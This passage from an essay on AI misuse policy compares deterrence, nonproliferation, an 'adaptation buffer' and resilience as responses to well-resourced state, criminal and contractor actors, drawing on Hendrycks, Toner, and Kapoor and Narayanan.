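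DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, which accidentally let Anthropic see cases it would otherwise have missed, because these customers had all chosen a Chinese model. The customers included engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police, and an IT worker handling data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry.

Even when an operator does use Claude, Anthropic loses sight of the work once it leaves the company's servers, as with Mali's interception platform.

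The undercount also varies by actor. The criminal group in the test might appear in several companies' reports and the contractor in one, but the state service would appear in none. An analyst who divided a security budget according to published cases would spend too little on defending against the actor with the most resources. Reports from victims, network operators and intelligence agencies can fill some of the gap, because they do not depend on which model the attacker used.

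### Denial, preparation and resilience

If most controls only delay a well-resourced actor, governments have to decide how much to spend on that delay and how to use the extra time. Three groups of writers have answered differently, partly because they have different actors in mind.

#### Denial and deterrence

"Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence against rival superpowers and nonproliferation against terrorists and other rogue actors. Under deterrence, a state that tries to gain dominance by building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, should expect other states to sabotage the project. Nonproliferation means tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

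Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later defended the deterrence half in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Critics had objected that threats of sabotage could start a war, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race to build advanced AI itself creates this danger. They recommend that states agree on escalation steps and make clear which activities would provoke them, above all AI research carried out by AI systems without people. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. An earlier critique, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that rival projects are harder to observe than the original paper acknowledges. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but consider this a danger of any such race.

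The strategy relies on large targets. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and hot to put underground easily. The state service's three servers would fit in an ordinary office building, and no government would risk a war over them. Deterrence might keep the same state from racing to superintelligence, but it does nothing to stop its hacking.

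"Deterrence" also has a second meaning in this debate. Gekker and colleagues' experts favour a national deterrence strategy meant to stop other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors want a rival's frontier projects to remain open to sabotage.

#### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the Georgetown workshop report on agents, objects to the nonproliferation half in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes the goal of tracking the most advanced systems, which keep getting more expensive to build, from the goal of keeping a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from dangerous people. The second goal gets harder every year because the ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors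 had to watch anyone with enough soil.

Toner's alternative is to treat the time between the first model with an ability and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". Defenders would use the buffer to train the staff of utilities, build better security tools, and stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. Modest delays to open releases would lengthen it, and so would earlier warning:

time to prepare = warning before the first capable model + time until open-weight models catch up

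If evaluators saw an ability coming six months ahead and open-weight models took another three to seven months to catch up, defenders would have nine to 13 months. That is little time for a hospital that replaces its computers every five years. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or if several new threats arrive at once.

She has terrorists and hackers in mind, and she makes an exception for policies aimed at the frontier. Eight chips are enough to run V4 Flash. She thinks export controls cannot stop someone from stacking that many in a basement, but can limit how many actors build the largest clusters.

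Since then, Toner has turned to the contest between the United States and China. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, she said there was little agreement on what the chip controls were for, which makes it hard to tell whether they are succeeding. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that she told a Senate hearing the AI would win any race between the two countries.

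#### Resilience over restriction

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting the spread of AI becomes less practical as more developers appear, and also blocks beneficial uses. They recommended reducing the harm that a given ability causes once it has spread. Lennart Heim, a co-author, also helped design several of the proposed controls on computing power, so support for the two approaches overlaps.

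Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", think nonproliferation can provide a few months' delay at most. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they give the example of automated tools for finding software flaws. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, but defenders have also used them to make software safer. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that early internet attacks did a lot of damage before defences improved, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They recommend testing these institutions' systems with AI, paying people to report flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

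The essay also defines the "extraordinary" interventions it opposes. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June 2026 order that cut off every customer's access to Fable and Mythos fits much of this description. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the White House acted after Amazon warned officials about a way around Fable's safeguards.

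Kapoor and Narayanan are mainly concerned with attackers who exploit badly defended institutions, like the criminal group in the test. Better defences at hospitals and schools would leave that group with fewer easy victims, whichever model it used.

#### Where they disagree

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American chip controls a modest intervention and accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by only a year or two.

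It is unclear whether anyone would use the time gained by a delay to build better defences. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the American government is bad at all three. Unless it improves, a delay would only postpone the harm. But a government that cannot organise better defences may also struggle to enforce restrictions that grow more demanding as AI gets cheaper.

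The case for denial also depends on how much damage a single successful attack can do. It is strongest in biology, because a society may not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic, whereas a company can recover from a stolen database and learn from the attack. Even a few months' delay may help a lot in biology if it gives time for a vaccine or better screening to be ready first.

Resilience also requires a defender who can act. A ministry can replace its keys, but a telephone subscriber in Mali cannot protect a network that the state is tapping, and no software update will protect a village from the contractor's drones. Controls on access and on the supply of parts may only slow such operations, but the people targeted have few other protections.
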